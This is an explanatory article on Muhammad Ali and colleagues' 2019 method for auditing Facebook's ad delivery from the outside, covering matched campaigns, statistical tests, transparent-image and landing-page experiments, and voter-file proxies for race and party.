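# Muhammad Ali's method for auditing ad delivery algorithms from the outside

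## Ad targeting, ad delivery and the problem the audit had to solve

Platforms such as Facebook let advertisers describe the people they want to reach, then choose which of those people see the ad. An audit of ad delivery tests the platform's choice. In 2019 six researchers published a way for an ordinary advertiser to run such an audit without access to the platform's code or internal data. Computer scientists call this a black-box audit because it relies only on the system's inputs and outputs.

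*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) has two equal first authors, Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski, both then at Northeastern University. Their co-authors were Alan Mislove, Ali's doctoral adviser at Northeastern; Aleksandra Korolova of the University of Southern California; and Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights. The six say that initial experiments by Hannah Masuga, a graduate fellow at Upturn, inspired the project. They bought their ads as ordinary advertisers and spent over $8,500.

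Ali's master's thesis at Saarland University in Germany, finished in 2018, measured bias in the attributes that Facebook offers advertisers for choosing an audience. At Northeastern he turned to what the platform does after the advertiser has chosen. His dissertation, *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising* (2023), starts from the observation that the same algorithms that predict whether someone wants a pair of boots also determine whether that person is shown a job. A wrong or stereotyped prediction about boots does little harm, but Ali argues that one can do real harm when the ad is for work or housing, carries a political message, or is a scam. Ali's CV lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI from October 2023, and he writes on his homepage that he now spends much of his time on the safety and evaluation of large language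 models.

### Who chooses the audience

To run an ad on Facebook, an advertiser supplies the ad creative (the headline, text and image), sets a budget and picks an objective, which is the result the platform should maximise, such as clicks or reach. The advertiser also chooses which users may see the ad, a step called ad targeting. The simplest targeting options are age, gender and location. Facebook also offers more than a thousand attributes that it infers from people's behaviour. Advertisers can instead upload a list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, which Facebook matches to accounts to create a Custom Audience.

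Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which people in the targeted audience see an ad. The platform has to choose because a budget is seldom large enough to reach everyone in that audience, as *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains, and it does not choose at random. Facebook's help pages told advertisers that it shows an ad to those in the target audience "who are likely to get you that optimization event", meaning the click, sale or view that the advertiser asked for.

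In a 2019 legal filing, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) distinguished an ad's "eligible audience", which the advertiser defines, from its "actual audience", which the platform selects from the eligible one. An advertiser can make the eligible audience as broad and balanced as it likes and still have little control over the actual audience.

### The auction

The selection happens through auctions. Each time a user's screen has room for an ad, the platform holds one among all the ads whose eligible audience includes that user. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023), in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, give the rule as

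total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

and the ad with the highest total value gets the slot. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants. Ad quality is a score that draws on users' feedback and on predictions from the ad's image and text. Even the bid is usually Facebook's work, since most advertisers state a budget and let the platform bid for them. All three terms, in other words, come out of machine-learning models.

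In a hypothetical example of the rule, an advertiser bids $5 per click for an ad with a quality score of 0.01. The platform predicts a 2% chance that one user will click and a 1% chance that another will.

- First user: 5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.11
- Second user: 5 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06

A rival ad with a total value of 0.08 for both users loses the first and wins the second. Now let the first user stand for most men in the audience and the second for most women. The ad goes to men. The advertiser never mentioned gender, and the predictions differed only by a factor of two, but an auction has one winner, so a moderate difference in prediction can turn into an all-or-nothing difference in who sees the ad. (Real rivals vary from auction to auction, which softens the effect.)

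Price also affects delivery. According to *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of advertising measurement, Facebook runs a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the minimum it needed to win. In the example, the advertiser would pay about $3.50 a click for the first user but would have to bid more than $7 to reach the second.

It is less clear which part of the formula accounts for the individual user. Ali and colleagues found that Facebook defined the estimated action rate as how well an ad does with users in general, and counted its interest to a particular user under quality. Later documentation, which Ali quotes in the dissertation, defines the action rate as an estimate about a particular person. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers from Facebook's parent company, describes an "effective bid" that already includes the probability of the desired result. These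 differences matter little to an outside auditor, because the total always includes an estimate of how well the ad suits the user, which the advertiser never sees. The platforms also have poorly documented rules for spreading a budget over the day and for not showing one advertiser's ads to the same person in quick succession.

### Five explanations for one lopsided audience

Suppose an employer advertises a job to all adults in the United States, and Facebook reports that 80% of the people who saw the ad were men. That imbalance could have several different causes.

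1. The advertiser's targeting. Here the employer targeted everyone, but an outsider who only sees the ad would not know that. The employer might have excluded women, or uploaded a list of past applicants who were mostly men.
2. Who was online. If more men than women used Facebook in the hours when the ad ran, more men had a chance to see it.
3. Competitors' bids. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an ad on a small budget will lose the auctions for women and win those for men, even when the platform predicts the same click rate for both. An old Facebook help page, which HUD later quoted, told advertisers as much: where men were cheaper and more plentiful, the system would spend more of the budget on men.
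4. Users' reactions. Men may have clicked more often in the first hours, and the platform then sent the ad to more men.
5. The platform's own predictions. A model may have classified the image and text before anyone saw the ad, and aimed it at men from the start.

These explanations assign responsibility differently. The advertiser is responsible for the first, and nobody is responsible for the second. The platform can say that it merely runs a market in the third case and that it follows its users in the fourth. Only the fifth is clearly the platform's own doing. The last two overlap, since a model that predicts clicks has learned from past clicks. But reactions to a particular ad cannot explain a lopsided audience that exists before people have had time to react, so timing offers one way to separate the two.

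### What earlier studies could not separate

Researchers had observed skewed online advertising well before 2019. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's ads. Each first name was one that American parents had given mainly to Black babies or mainly to white babies. Many searches brought up ads for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some of these ads suggested that the person had been arrested, whether or not the company held an arrest record under that name. On the Reuters site, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely than a white-identifying name to bring up such an ad, a difference that chance alone would produce less than one time in a thousand.

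Sweeney left open why "arrest" ads appeared more often for Black names, because settling the question required knowledge of the inner workings of Google's system. Instant Checkmate, the advertiser, might have written more "arrest" ads for those names. Or it might have supplied the same texts for everyone, and the people searching had clicked the "arrest" version more often when the name was a Black one. Google let an advertiser submit several versions of an ad for the same search, and gave more weight over time to the version that drew the most clicks. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it gave Google the same texts for groups of last names, with no regard to first names.

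Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, had a tighter design than Sweeney's study. Their tool, AdFisher, ran simulated users in automated browsers, randomly set their gender to male or female on Google's Ad Settings page, sent them all to websites about jobs, and then collected the ads Google showed them on the *Times of India* site. An ad headed "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only", from a career-coaching agency, appeared 1,816 times to the simulated men and 311 times to the simulated women. Because the assignment was random, Datta and colleagues could conclude that the gender setting caused the difference, which is more than Sweeney could establish. But the agency might have asked Google to show the ad to men, and they say they cannot assign blame. When they repeated the experiment in July 2014, the agency's ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170,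 all to simulated men and too few for a statistical test. They could not tell from the ads they received who had made the change.

Both studies observed other people's ads, so neither could rule out the first explanation on the list. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ruled it out by running ads of their own. As Ali and colleagues recount, the ads promoted careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and Facebook delivered them to more men than women, even though it had more female users and the women clicked more often. Users' reactions should have skewed delivery toward women. Lambrecht and Tucker's hypothesis was the third explanation, that advertisers compete harder for women because women click more, so a modest bid loses.

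That is plausible, but hard to confirm from ads for a single subject. High prices for women would tilt every ad toward men, whatever its subject, while a prediction that women do not want science jobs would tilt only ads for those jobs. Telling the two apart requires a second ad on a different subject, aimed at the same users and run against the same competitors at the same time. Ali and colleagues built their design on this comparison.

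### "No evidence": the dispute of March 2019

On March 28, 2019, HUD charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. This was an administrative charge, though newspapers called it a lawsuit. HUD (2019) announced that an administrative law judge would hear the case unless one of the parties chose federal court.

Much of HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* concerns targeting tools, such as a button for excluding men or women and a map on which an advertiser could draw a red line around a neighbourhood. The rest concerns delivery. HUD alleged that Facebook alone determines who actually sees an ad, that it considers sex and close proxies for other protected traits when it does so, and that an advertiser who deliberately targets a broad audience may still not reach one. HUD reasoned that the pages people "like" differ sharply by race, sex and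 other protected traits, so a system that groups users by their likes and assumes they share an interest in housing ads will recreate those same groups, even if nobody intends it to.

HUD's argument about the mechanism is reasonable, but its proof is thin. In the charge, HUD asserts that housing ads had reached audiences of tens of thousands who were nearly all men or nearly all women, but it gives no measurements and does not separate delivery from the other explanations. Facebook criticized this lack of evidence. "HUD had no evidence and finding that our AI systems discriminate against people," the company told ProPublica, the investigative newsroom that had first exposed its exclusion tools in 2016. A spokesperson added that Facebook had declined, for privacy reasons, to give HUD data on who actually sees ads, so the company was faulting HUD for lacking evidence that Facebook itself had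 withheld.

A lot hung on the answer. A week earlier, in settling several other lawsuits, Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. If targeting was the whole problem, that went a long way toward fixing it. If delivery skewed audiences too, it did nothing about that part, and it might make things worse, because broader targeting leaves the platform more people to choose among. There was also the matter of liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from responsibility for what others publish on them, and Facebook had argued in court that its advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". That defence is harder to keep up if the platform decides who sees them. (HUD's charge led in June 2022 to a federal complaint by the Justice Department (2022)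 and a settlement.)

Ali, Sapiezynski and their co-authors published the first version of their paper on April 3, six days after the charge. They did not need the data that Facebook had refused to give HUD, because Facebook gives every advertiser a running count of how many people each of its ads has reached, broken down by age, gender and location. The count is not broken down by race, so the researchers had to find another way to measure delivery by race.

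### Skew is not yet discrimination

Ali and colleagues use "skew" to mean a difference in demographic make-up between the people reached by two ads that ran to the same audience at the same time. They do not claim that skew is always wrong. An ad for cosmetics that reaches mostly women may reinforce a stereotype, but it is unlikely to raise legal concerns. The same pattern in ads for jobs or housing is, in their words, "potentially discriminatory in a legal sense", because federal law protects access to those. They leave it to lawyers to decide whether such skew breaks the law. Datta and colleagues had made a similar distinction. They had shown discrimination in the sense of a difference in treatment, but they expected people to disagree about whether it was unjust.

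Under this definition, one ad's uneven audience is not enough to show skew. Suppose an ad targets a list that is half Black and half white, and 60% of the people it reaches are Black. The Black people on the list may be more likely to have Facebook accounts, or may have been online more that afternoon. The 60% becomes evidence of skew only if another ad, sent to the same list during the same hours, reaches a different audience, such as one that is 40% Black.

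## Running matched campaigns to isolate the platform's choices

An auditor runs paired ads together with the same audience, budget and settings, changing only the feature being tested. Ali and colleagues started each set at the same time, so that if more women than men were on Facebook that afternoon, this was true for every ad in the set. Most of the ads had a budget of $20 a day and ran for about six hours. They targeted adults of any gender in the United States and used the "Traffic" objective, which tells Facebook to look for people who will click through to a website.

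Facebook's Marketing API lets software place ads and fetch their statistics. While the ads ran, the researchers queried it every two minutes for the latest impressions, reach and clicks. They measured audiences by reach because it counts each person once, while impressions count every time an ad is shown. They calculated the share of men by dividing the number of men reached by the total number of men and women reached. This leaves out people whose gender Facebook listed as "uncategorized", at most about 1% of an audience.

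The result of a single run could be due to chance, so the researchers often ran several copies of an ad. To stop the copies from bidding against each other for the same people, they generated 20 lists of a million random, valid North American phone numbers and uploaded each list as a Custom Audience. Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each. It still showed some ads outside North America, perhaps because people were travelling or had registered with fake numbers, so the researchers also restricted delivery to the United States. The two ads in a pair shared a list, because the comparison depends on both targeting the same people, but each pair used a different list.

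The separate lists mattered less than expected. When the researchers repeated some experiments on all US users, where their own ads could compete with each other in the same auctions, they saw equivalent skews.

### How large a difference counts

Only a difference between the audiences of ads that targeted the same people at the same time is evidence of skew. In one of the experiments below, ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 43% men, while matched ads with feminine pictures reached one that was 39% men. The masculine pictures had therefore shifted delivery toward men, even though most of the people they reached were women.

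The auditor then has to ask whether chance could have produced the gap. Ali and colleagues use a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is the share of men in both audiences combined. The denominator is the typical gap that chance alone would produce.

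In a hypothetical example, two ads reach 2,000 people each, and men make up 55% of the first ad's audience and 49% of the second's. Men are then 52% of the combined audience.

- Typical chance gap: √(0.52 × 0.48 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0158
- Z = 0.06 / 0.0158 ≈ 3.8

Ali and colleagues require a Z of at least 2.576 in either direction, which chance alone would produce in about one in a hundred comparisons. The invented six-point gap passes easily. Had each ad reached only 200 people, the same gap would give a Z of 1.2 and the auditor could conclude nothing. With millions of people, even a trivial gap would pass, so the auditor must also consider the size of the gap. Later audits typically accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024).

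An auditor who makes many comparisons will get some false alarms even with a 1% significance threshold. For one set of ads that required 55 comparisons, Ali and colleagues divided the threshold by 55, and most of the differences remained significant. After a reader, Martin Goodson, pointed out that the error bars in an early version were wrong, they switched to a formula that cannot produce a share below zero or above one, which did not change their conclusions.

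### Budget alone

Ali and colleagues ran their own ads to rule out the advertiser's targeting as an explanation, and ran them simultaneously to rule out differences in who was online. They then tested Lambrecht and Tucker's hypothesis that a modest bid loses to competitors' bids when the viewer is a woman. They kept the ad and audience fixed and changed only the daily budget, running several copies each at $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50.

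The ads with the smallest budgets reached audiences that were over 55% men, and those with the largest budgets reached audiences that were under 45% men. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ads targeted all US users and −0.73 when they targeted the phone-number lists. So the market can skew an audience even when the ad's content stays the same. From then on, the researchers gave every ad in an experiment the same budget and bidding strategy.

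### Taking an ad apart

They next made two ads that they expected to appeal to different people, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. The barest version of each had no headline or text, only a blank white image and a link to bodybuilding.com or elle.com. The audiences for these versions were 48% and 40% men, respectively. Adding text or a headline changed little, but when each ad included its own image, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 91% men and the cosmetics ad's was 5% men.

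The paper gives several figures for the share of men in the bodybuilding ad's audience. In this piece-by-piece run, the share was 48% without the picture and 91% with it. The paper also reports an average of over 75%, and gives "over 80%" in its introduction without naming a run. Every version with the picture reached a far higher share of men than the cosmetics ad ever did.

The researchers then swapped the pictures, running the bodybuilding text with the cosmetics image and the cosmetics text with the bodybuilding image. The audiences still differed, but less. The ad with the bodybuilding image and cosmetics text came closest to an even split between men and women. According to a stronger claim in the paper's introduction, the cosmetics image drew women at the full rate regardless of the text. Ali concludes in his dissertation that the image is not the only element driving the skew.

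The two-minute readings showed what final totals would have hidden: the original ads had skewed audiences from the earliest readings, before many people could have reacted. In another run, the researchers let the two ads deliver normally for 6 hours and 32 minutes, then swapped their images. Within an hour, the gender proportions had reversed. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so clicks do not explain the reversal.

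This is good evidence that users' reactions were not the cause, but it does not rule them out. People saw the new pictures during that hour, and Facebook may record behavior that it does not report to advertisers, such as how long someone looks at an ad.

### Pictures that nobody could see

Ali and colleagues needed ads that looked the same to people but different to Facebook's software. Many image files store a transparency value for each pixel, called the alpha channel. The researchers made five stereotypically masculine pictures and five stereotypically feminine ones 98% transparent. The picture data stayed in the file, but on a white background a person saw only a white square. According to The Intercept, the originals included a martial-arts fight and a rose.

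Facebook rejected fully transparent images as duplicates, so the researchers made them 98% transparent instead. With the "Traffic" objective, Facebook boosted the contrast until the pictures became visible again. The researchers switched to the "Reach" objective, which is meant to show an ad to as many different people as possible, and targeted themselves to check that the ads appeared blank in the phone app and on the website.

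The researchers ran 25 ads at once, all with the same headline, text and link: the ten visible pictures, the ten transparent versions and five truly blank images. On the phone-number lists, men made up over 43% of the audience for the masculine pictures and 39% for the feminine ones. When the ads targeted all US users, the gap widened to roughly 58% against 44%, and the Z statistic for the transparent ads alone was over 10. The researchers had predicted a wider gap because a larger audience gives the platform more people to choose from.

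In both settings, Ali and colleagues found no measurable difference between who received the ads with transparent pictures and who received the ads with visible ones. This is hard to explain if delivery depends mainly on viewers' reactions, and they conclude that Facebook classifies images automatically and uses the result to steer ads. They do not know how the classifier works. It may read the hidden picture data or pick up faint traces in the nearly white square.

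### One ad, two landing pages

The barest bodybuilding and cosmetics ads had differed by eight points even though only their links were different. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2021), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues varied the page that Facebook saw behind an ad's link. Their ads showed an American flag, urged people to register to vote and linked to a nondescript web address. The researchers' server sent people who clicked to a government page about voting. When Facebook's crawler, the program that inspects the pages behind ads, visited the same address, the server detected it and returned a page from Donald Trump's campaign for one ad and from Bernie Sanders's for the other.

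The researchers ran both ads for two days, at $40 a day each. They targeted users in one city, about 3,000 whom Facebook had labelled likely to engage with liberal content and 3,600 whom it had labelled likely to engage with conservative content. Facebook showed the "Sanders" ad more to the liberal group and the "Trump" ad more to the conservative group, although users could not have told the two ads apart.

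Reaching the first 1,000 conservatives also cost 1.4 times as much with the Sanders page behind the ad as with the Trump page. Among liberals, the Trump page was more expensive by the same ratio. Ali's dissertation, which adds a third ad with a neutral page behind it, reports ratios of 1.5 for the Sanders page among conservatives and 1.2 for the Trump page among liberals.

The penalty was larger for recognisable campaign ads. In August 2019 the researchers spent up to $100 a day for a week on each combination of ad and audience, and told Facebook to show an ad to each person at most once a week. The Trump ad reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders ad reached 17,964. Reaching a thousand liberals ended up costing $21 with the Sanders ad and over $40 with the Trump ad. A neutral ad about voting reached about 23,000 people in each group, so the two groups were about equally available.

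People's reactions to these ads may have affected the results. Ads with a larger share of "like" and "love" among their reactions tended to have lower prices (a correlation of −0.91). Ali and colleagues accept that reactions can amplify a skew but hold that its main source is the classification of the ad. As evidence, they cite the identical-looking ads, as well as short, cheap runs that were skewed despite drawing almost no engagement.

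### Identical competition still leaves a market

Ali and colleagues argue that paired ads face identical competition because the same users are eligible for both, at the same time and against the same rivals. If the platform ignored content, the two audiences should look alike, even if neither was balanced. They differ, so something other than competition must be causing the difference.

The argument is sound, but the market can still affect the result. Suppose an ad needs a total value of 0.08 to win a slot for women and 0.05 for men, because other advertisers compete harder for women. An ad that scores 0.09 with everybody wins slots for both. A less engaging ad that scores 0.07 with everybody wins only the slots for men. The two ads reach different audiences even though the platform predicted that men and women would be equally interested in each ad. A skew between paired ads therefore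 shows that content affected delivery, but does not by itself show that the platform matched the content to a gender.

Two results make the duller-ad explanation unlikely as a general account. First, a fiftyfold change in budget moved the share of men by around ten points, while a change of picture moved it from 5% to 91%. Second, each political ad cost more only with the opposing side, but an ad that Facebook rated as dull for everyone should cost more with both audiences. The explanation remains somewhat plausible for smaller gaps between two ads without this price pattern.

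### What the advertiser asked for

Most of the 2019 ads used the Traffic objective, which has the platform look for people who are likely to click. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, list the advertiser's objective as a separate source of skew for this reason. If groups differ in how readily they click, an objective based on clicks can skew delivery without anyone intending it, and responsibility is then open to dispute.

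The objection does not apply to the experiments with transparent images or partisan landing pages, because both used the Reach objective. In the political study, Ali and colleagues add that they paid for impressions under this objective, so Facebook had no direct financial reason to favour users who were likely to click.

Facebook did not dispute the measurements in its public replies. In 2019 it told The Intercept that it had changed its targeting tools, which was "only a first step", and that it was looking at its delivery system and exploring further changes. It was less conciliatory about the political study. "Ads should be relevant to the people who see them," the spokesman Joe Osborne told The Washington Post, in a statement reprinted in Northeastern University's *Facebook has already decided how you’re going to vote*. Osborne added that campaigns can reach whomever they want with the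 right targeting, objective and spending. Mislove replied that when Facebook optimises for relevance, it also optimises for its own profit margin.

Osborne has a point about spending. In a summary of *Ad Delivery Algorithms* for Upturn, Rieke, Ali and colleagues write that the effect is strongest with small budgets. But having to spend more to reach the other side is the penalty the study measured.

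### People who saw both ads

The Z test assumes that the two audiences are independent samples. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) acknowledges that this assumption fails if one person sees both ads, and that audit used a large audience to make overlap rare. Advertisers cannot check how many people saw both ads because they receive counts without names. In the transparent-image experiment, each user could have received up to three of the ads.

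Overlap alone should, if anything, make the test too cautious, because someone who sees both ads adds one to each count and nothing to the difference. Competition between the ads is a bigger concern. Platforms space out ads from the same advertiser, so a man who has just seen the bodybuilding ad may not be shown the cosmetics ad for a while, and a slight preference could grow into a large gap. To check for this in the political study, the researchers reran some campaigns separately and found similar skews.

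The formula treats every person reached as a separate draw, so it also can't account for the fact that a single classification of an image can redirect thousands of deliveries at once. A Z of 10 means that these two audiences differed, but it doesn't show whether another picture of a rose would get the same result. That is why it was useful to test five pictures of each kind.

### Other advertisers' ads

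Ali and colleagues repeatedly say that their results describe their own ads and not, for instance, political ads in general. To test how widely their political results held, they used a second advertising account linked to an unrelated page and varied total budgets from $10 to $100. The results were similar in both tests. The budgets were realistic, since 82% of political ads on Facebook cost less than $100 in an analysis Ali cites. The tests did not cover a presidential campaign with a long history on the platform.

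Much broader evidence has since come from Meta itself. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the company, examined 181,890 A/B tests in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. In these tests, advertisers compare versions of a campaign, and Meta assigns each user at random to one version, so nobody in a test can see both. The audiences still differed: a quarter of the comparisons of user characteristics showed a gap significant at the 5% level, whereas chance would produce one in twenty. Burtch and colleagues call this divergence intentional, because it lets advertisers see how each version would perform in ordinary use.

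Many of those tests compared campaigns with different settings. Among the 46,912 tests in which the campaigns had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding, 32% were significant when advertisers asked for conversions, such as sales, compared with 18% when they asked for awareness, the family of objectives that includes reach. The awareness rate was lower even though those tests were larger on average and so better able to detect small gaps.

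Burtch and colleagues could eliminate the imbalance only under strict conditions: a single still image per ad, an awareness objective, identical settings and about one impression per person. Only three of the tests met these conditions, along with 17 more from a two-year search. One of the researchers also ran a purpose-built test of five ads, with a reach objective and delivery limited to the Facebook news feed, and found no detectable imbalance. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 experiments, in which transparent pictures and hidden landing pages skewed delivery under the Reach objective as well. The system may have changed in six years, or the five ads may have differed less from one another than pictures of a rose and a fight do. The analysis also used a 1% sample of 1.8 million impressions, or about 3,600 per ad if they were evenly spread. That is enough to detect a gap like the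 one between bodybuilding and cosmetics, but it could miss a two-point gap.

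## Using voter records and location reports to infer race and party

Facebook reports the regions where people saw an ad but not their race. Ali and colleagues therefore uploaded lists on which all the white people lived in one group of regions and all the Black people lived in another, so that they could infer a viewer's race from the region where that person saw the ad.

The regions were Designated Market Areas (DMAs), which are groups of US counties that receive similar television and radio broadcasts, as defined by the ratings company Nielsen. The people came from North Carolina's voter file, a public record of each registered voter's name, address, race and, often, phone number. The procedure has four steps.

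1. Divide the state's most populous DMAs into two sets.
2. Take white voters from one set and about as many Black voters from the other, and upload them together as one Custom Audience.
3. Run all the ads in the experiment to that audience at the same time.
4. Ask Facebook for each ad's reach by DMA, and count everyone reached in the first set as white and everyone reached in the second as Black.

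The researchers built three such audiences:

| Audience | Wilmington, Raleigh–Durham | Charlotte, Greensboro, Greenville–New Bern, Greenville–Spartanburg |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| B | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |
| C | 900,002 white voters | 892,097 Black voters |

A and B have no voters in common. C contains everyone in A plus more voters arranged the same way, to make the audience as large as possible. In tests with random phone numbers, the researchers had given every pair of ads its own list. The voter file was too small for that, so all the ads in an experiment on race shared an audience. The researchers accepted the resulting competition among their own ads because it had made little difference in earlier tests.

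### Separating race from place

In audiences A and C, every white person lives around Raleigh or Wilmington. An ad that appealed to people in Raleigh, whatever their race, would therefore seem to favour white users. Audience B swaps the locations of the two races, so running the same ads to both A and B shows whether race or location explains the difference.

In an invented example, the method estimates that a neutral ad's audience is 50% white with both A and B. It estimates that the audience of a second ad, run alongside the first, is 60% white with A.

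- If the second ad also reads as about 60% white with B, it favours white users, since it reached more of them wherever they lived.
- If it reads as 40% white with B, the cause is geography. In both runs, 60% of the people it reached were around Raleigh and Wilmington, and only their race had changed.

Real results can reflect both race and place. Readings of 62% with A and 54% with B average 58%, which suggests that race accounts for eight of A's 12 points above 50% and place for the other four. But averaging only removes effects that apply to everyone in a region, so it would not remove a preference found only among, say, Black residents of Charlotte.

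### Music, jobs and housing

The researchers first tried the proxy on something harmless, advertising three lists of the year's best albums to audience C. The ad for a general top 30 reached an audience that was 45% white, compared with 80% for country music and 13% for hip-hop. If tastes in music differ by race, a system designed to show ads to interested people should produce differences like these.

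They then advertised eleven kinds of job, from artificial intelligence developer and lawyer to janitor and taxi driver. Each job's ad had five versions, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. The ads ran for 24 hours with the Traffic objective and linked to suitable listings on a real job site. The audience for lumber jobs was 72% white and 90% male, while the audience for taxi jobs was about 75% Black. The audience for janitor jobs was over 75% Black and over 65% female, and the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female.

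All the job ads went to audience C, with no flipped run. This does not affect the gender results, because Facebook reports gender directly, but it leaves the evidence on race incomplete. The location reports show only that the taxi ads went mostly to people in and around Charlotte, Greensboro and the two Greenville markets, and the lumber ads to people around Raleigh and Wilmington. Local demand for taxi drivers and lumberjacks would have to differ enormously within one state to produce a 47-point gap, so race is the likelier explanation, but the experiment did not test this. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, a later paper, infers race the same way but avoids this problem by repeating every experiment on flipped audiences.

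Ali and colleagues did use the flipped pair for housing, where location matters most, because people in Wilmington might want cheap houses and people in Charlotte luxury rentals, whatever their race. They varied whether a home was for rent or for sale and whether it was a luxury property or a fixer-upper, and ran each ad for 12 hours to both A and B. They also ran a baseline ad with generic text and a link to Google. The audience ranged from about 51% Black for cheap houses for sale to over 72% Black for luxury rentals. Delivery skewed little by gender.

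The neutral baseline ad's audience was about 72% Black, and the luxury rental ads reached roughly the same audience that day. These figures therefore don't show Facebook steering luxury rentals toward Black users. The ad with the most even audience departed furthest from the baseline, toward white users. The researchers do not claim to know which feature of the ads caused this.

### Party registration and campaign donors

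North Carolina's voter file also records party registration, so the same method can infer party. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali and colleagues built audiences that combined Democrats from one set of DMAs with Republicans from the other. They made two pairs of audiences, swapping the parties' DMAs within each pair. Each of the four audiences had between 54,000 and 70,000 voters from each party.

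They also balanced the lists. Facebook had stopped telling advertisers how many uploaded records matched its users after researchers showed that the counts could leak private information about individuals, but it still estimated how many people an ad would reach in a day. The team entered a very large budget, such as $1 million a day, so that money would not limit the estimate, and then trimmed the larger group until the two estimates agreed.

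An ad for Bernie Sanders, an ad for Donald Trump and a neutral ad about voting each went to all four audiences, again with the Traffic objective. Democrats made up 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad, compared with 39% for the Trump ad and 47% for the neutral one. The flipped pairs make it unlikely that geography caused these differences.

The researchers expected a larger effect among campaign donors. They took donors to Sanders and Trump from federal election records and added small donors from a filing by ActBlue, a Democratic fundraising platform. Donors live all over the country, so the researchers randomly split all 210 US DMAs into two sets and built one flipped pair. This time the ads' audiences did not differ significantly.

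A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, since a gap as large as the 30 points among voters would pass the Z test with only a hundred people per ad. Ali and colleagues suggest that Facebook may not have known enough about these donors to judge which ad suited them. That guess is slightly odd, because donors are more politically active than most people, but it fits the finding that ads skewed when the researchers targeted people whom Facebook itself had labelled liberal or conservative, as in the landing-page test. Another possibility is that Facebook matched many donor records to the wrong people, which would have made the location reports a poor guide to party and obscured any real skew.

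### Errors in the proxy

In the 2019 experiments on race, about 10% of delivery fell outside the chosen DMAs. Some of the people reached there were probably travelling, and others may have moved since they registered to vote. The auditor leaves them out because their race is unknown. Leaving them out does little harm, because their share of delivery stayed about the same whatever the ad was for. The first version of the paper wrongly gave this share as 40–50%, and Ali and colleagues corrected the figure in the second. At Facebook's request, they also added the word "estimated" to the chart labels for the fraction of white users.

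People who turn up in the wrong set of DMAs are a bigger problem, because the auditor can't spot them. If a white voter from audience A has moved from Raleigh to Charlotte, Facebook reports a view in Charlotte and the auditor counts a Black viewer. Suppose this happens to a share e of each group, and let p be the true share of white people among those an ad reached. The auditor then reads a white share of

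p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one ad's measurement from another's cancels the constant term e, so a true gap D appears as (1 − 2e)D. A ten-point gap appears as nine points if 5% of viewers are misclassified, and as five points if 25% are. If the error rates differ between the two races, the factor becomes one minus the sum of the two rates.

If such errors are equally common for both ads, they shrink a gap but cannot create one. Housing ads could easily break this condition by appealing especially to people who have recently moved. More misclassification pulls a reading toward 50%, and the ads for cheap houses came out at 49% white. But to raise the baseline's 28% to 49% this way, nearly half the viewers would have to be in the wrong regions, which is implausibly many.

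Match rates by race are also unknown. Facebook does not report how many records it matched when a list contains several kinds of personal detail, so a list that is half white may produce an audience that is not half white. This matters little when the auditor compares paired ads. The matches may also be wrong. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (2026) explains that advertisers generally cannot link the people they reached to the records they uploaded. PredictWise, a survey company that has since closed, got around this by running surveys inside phone apps, which returned each phone's advertising ID along with the answers. Facebook gives an auditor only totals, so the auditor cannot check individual matches.

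The proxy also reduces race to two categories. Of the 7.56 million people in the North Carolina data, 93% gave their race as Black or white, and the researchers left out the rest. Fewer than 1% of the Black and white voters identified as Hispanic or Latino. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about ad delivery to Latino, Asian or Native American users, or to people who have not registered to vote.

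Few places publish the necessary records. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* lists seven states where voters report their own race: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee.

Meta also stopped supporting location breakdowns by DMA on June 22, 2026, and switched to regions called Comscore Markets, according to its developer notice *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026). An auditor today would have to build the lists around the new boundaries. The same method works with any region a platform reports, and an audit of LinkedIn had already used counties to infer gender.

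### Inferring race from names and addresses

Where voter files do not record race, an auditor can estimate it, commonly with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG estimates the probability that a person belongs to each race from the racial make-up of people with the same surname and of the area where the person lives. It still requires personal data, and Corpus and Koenecke (2026) point out in *Into the Unknown*, a study of a state agency's advertising, that advertisers would have to buy surnames and home addresses from data brokers.

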